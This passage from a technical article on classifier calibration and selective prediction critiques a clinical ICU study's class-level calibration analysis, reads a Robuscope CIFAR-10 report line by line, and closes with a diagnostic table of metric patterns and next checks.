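The experiments support using the list as a guide. Larger networks came closer to the oracle than small ones on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars. Classifiers were much less accurate at every coverage on images whose labels human annotators disagreed about. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the ranking most, because it combines different views of the same input. Distribution shift moved classifiers further from the oracle, both on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on tissue images from a hospital that had not supplied training data.

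Rabanser and Papernot also describe a test for whether the ranking could be better, which involves training a small second network to predict from the classifier's internal features whether each answer is wrong. If this network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the features contain information that the confidence doesn't reflect. On CIFAR-10, the second network gained hardly any advantage during training. On CIFAR-100, it gained a large advantage over plain and temperature-scaled confidence, but almost none over the five-network ensemble.

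The advantage is measured by squared error, which a second network can also reduce just by correcting overconfidence. Comparing the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of the two scores on held-out data would test the ranking alone.

### Calibration by class in a clinical study

An average over classes can hide a class on which the classifier's confidence is unreliable. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, looked for this in models that predict which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient has. Their main model, MedFuse, combines health records with chest X-rays. Its ECE, averaged over the conditions, was only 2.1%. When they separated patients by whether they had the condition, the error was 49.2% for those who had it and 8.9% for those who didn't.

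They interpret the 49.2% as severe overconfidence that doesn't show in the overall ECE. But their estimate of the class-level error groups cases by the true class, not by the predicted class as in their formal definition. Grouping by the true class can give even a calibrated model a large error, as with ECE₊ on the medical-device reports. If 6% of patients have a condition and the model gives every patient a probability of 0.06, the error is 94% for those who have the condition and 6% for the others. MedFuse shows almost the same pattern for "other upper respiratory disease", with errors of 92.1% and 5.5% and an overall ECE of 0.7%. The model probably couldn't distinguish well between patients with and without the disease, which isn't miscalibration.

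The study's measure of abstention has a similar problem. Lechuga López and colleagues withheld the most uncertain predictions and used AUROC to measure how well the model ranked the remaining patients with the condition above those without it. AUROC averaged 0.705 over all levels of withholding, compared with 0.739 when no predictions were withheld. van Dalen found that AUROC falls when the range of probabilities narrows, even if calibration is perfect. Withholding narrows the range when a condition is rare, because the most certain predictions are nearly all "no" and the patients who remain have similar, very low probabilities. The lower AUROC is therefore weak evidence that abstention failed, which is how Lechuga López and colleagues interpret it. The error rate among the kept predictions would show more directly whether abstaining helps.

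Two of the corrections that Lechuga López and colleagues tried fit the pattern of the ten-row table. Temperature scaling lowered ECE slightly, to 2.0%, and left the AUROC with abstention at 0.705. Each condition is a two-class problem, so temperature scaling couldn't change the ranking. Giving patients with rare conditions more weight in training raised that AUROC to 0.764 but worsened ECE to 4.9%. They caution that the gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant.

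Despite these problems, their advice to check each class is sound. The report should group predictions by predicted class, since a doctor using the model doesn't yet know the true one. For a rare condition, the model may classify only a few patients as ill, so the report should give that number beside the result.

### The CIFAR-10 example, line by line

Fraunhofer IKS's sample Robuscope report on a CIFAR-10 classifier includes more than the stability values discussed earlier. The report doesn't state the number of images, so the following assumes the standard CIFAR-10 test set, with 1,000 images in each of ten classes.

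**Accuracy** is 0.83 overall but lower for cats. The classifier labelled 16.8% of all cats as dogs, and these mistakes made up 49.1% of its errors on cats. It must therefore have misclassified about 34% of cats, twice the overall error rate.

The **ECE** is 0.04, which Robuscope rates as "ok" while recommending caution. That assessment is fair, because the value is well above the noise for 10,000 images. Other figures suggest overconfidence. The report lists the maximum calibration error as −0.16, and if the sign means accuracy minus confidence, confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.16 in the worst bin.

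A second clue is the threshold of 90.9%, where the share of errors withheld exceeds the share of right answers withheld by the widest margin. Raising the threshold slightly from there would withhold equal additional shares of both, so answers at the threshold must be as accurate as answers overall. Answers given at about 91% confidence were therefore right only about 83% of the time. This estimate is rough because many nearby thresholds do almost as well.

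ECE by class ranges from 0.01 for trucks to 0.11 for cats, a difference Robuscope calls significant. With 1,000 images and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier would typically have an ECE of 0.02 to 0.03, so the ranking of the eight classes at 0.05 or below means little, but cats and birds (0.10) stand out. Fraunhofer IKS doesn't explain whether it grouped images by true or predicted class. Grouping by true class would make a difficult class look miscalibrated, as in the clinical study.

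The report describes its **PRR of 0.62** as "moderate potential" to reduce errors by rejecting answers. This is fairly low for CIFAR-10, where Malinin and colleagues measured an average of 0.85 for single networks. It also seems slightly too low given the other published data. A confidence threshold of 65% withholds 50% of the errors and 9% of the right answers, and a gap threshold of 0.8 withholds 83% of the errors and 23% of the right answers. Joining these and the other published points with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.84 and a PRR of 0.67. The retained-set version of PRR would be about 0.8. Without the report's formula, one can't tell where the difference comes from.

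The two stability scores are 0.85 and 0.44. Robuscope advises addressing the 0.44, the score for errors, but this may be too harsh, because even a calibrated classifier has a stability well above zero on its errors. The user should compute the reference values from the file before trying to fix anything.

The 17% of errors with a gap above 0.8 make up about 4% of all answers with such a gap. If the mean confidence of those answers is 0.96, a calibrated classifier would make just as many errors. If it is 0.98, the classifier makes twice as many errors as it should. The published figures don't include this mean, so we can't tell whether the classifier is overconfident on these answers.

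Robuscope reports that the 65% threshold halves the error, from 16.68% to 8.33% of all images, while the classifier still handles 75.91% of them correctly. Because the classifier answers only 84.24% of the images, the error rate among its answers falls less, from 16.7% to 9.9%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the burden of a referral, but more than half of the withheld answers are wrong. Moving to a gap threshold of 0.8 would cut the error rate to about 4%, but it would withhold about two right answers for each further error withheld.

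Some statements in the sample report need checking. It gives the share of images handled without any error as both 12.6% and 12.0%. It names cats as the class with the lowest error across all thresholds and ships as a much worse one, which contradicts everything else about these classes, so the names are probably swapped. It also strongly recommends addressing dogs mistaken for ships, because their mean confidence is 90.7%. This mistake isn't among the ten most common, so the mean may come from only a few images.

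### From pattern to next check

The table lists combinations of results and the most likely cause of each. These explanations assume there is enough data, since almost any of these patterns can arise by chance in a small dataset.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Low ECE, PRR near 0, similar stability on right and wrong answers | Confidence barely varies, or varies for reasons unrelated to errors | Plot the confidences; test an ensemble or a second network that predicts errors |
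| High ECE, high PRR | The order is good but the scale is wrong | Compare mean confidence with accuracy; fit a temperature on separate data |
| Low ECE, moderate PRR, clearly positive stability on errors | Often normal for a calibrated classifier on a hard task | Compute the values the classifier would have if its confidences were calibrated |
| Low ECE, but several errors at very high confidence | Wrong labels, unfamiliar inputs or a local cluster of mistakes | Inspect those inputs and their labels by hand |
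| Good overall values, one poor class | The class resembles another, is rare or has unreliable labels | Group by predicted class, with counts; look at the most common confusions |
| ECE falls after a correction, and so does PRR | The correction gave many answers the same confidence | Count the distinct confidence values; try temperature scaling instead |
| ECE rises on new data, PRR stays about the same | Accuracy fell but confidence didn't | Label a sample of the new data; compare the class frequencies |
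| PRR and stability get worse although accuracy improves | The new version fixed the errors that were easiest to catch | Compare the errors left at the threshold in use |
| Negative PRR, or higher stability on errors than on correct answers | A reversed score or labels in the wrong order | Check a few entries of the file by hand |
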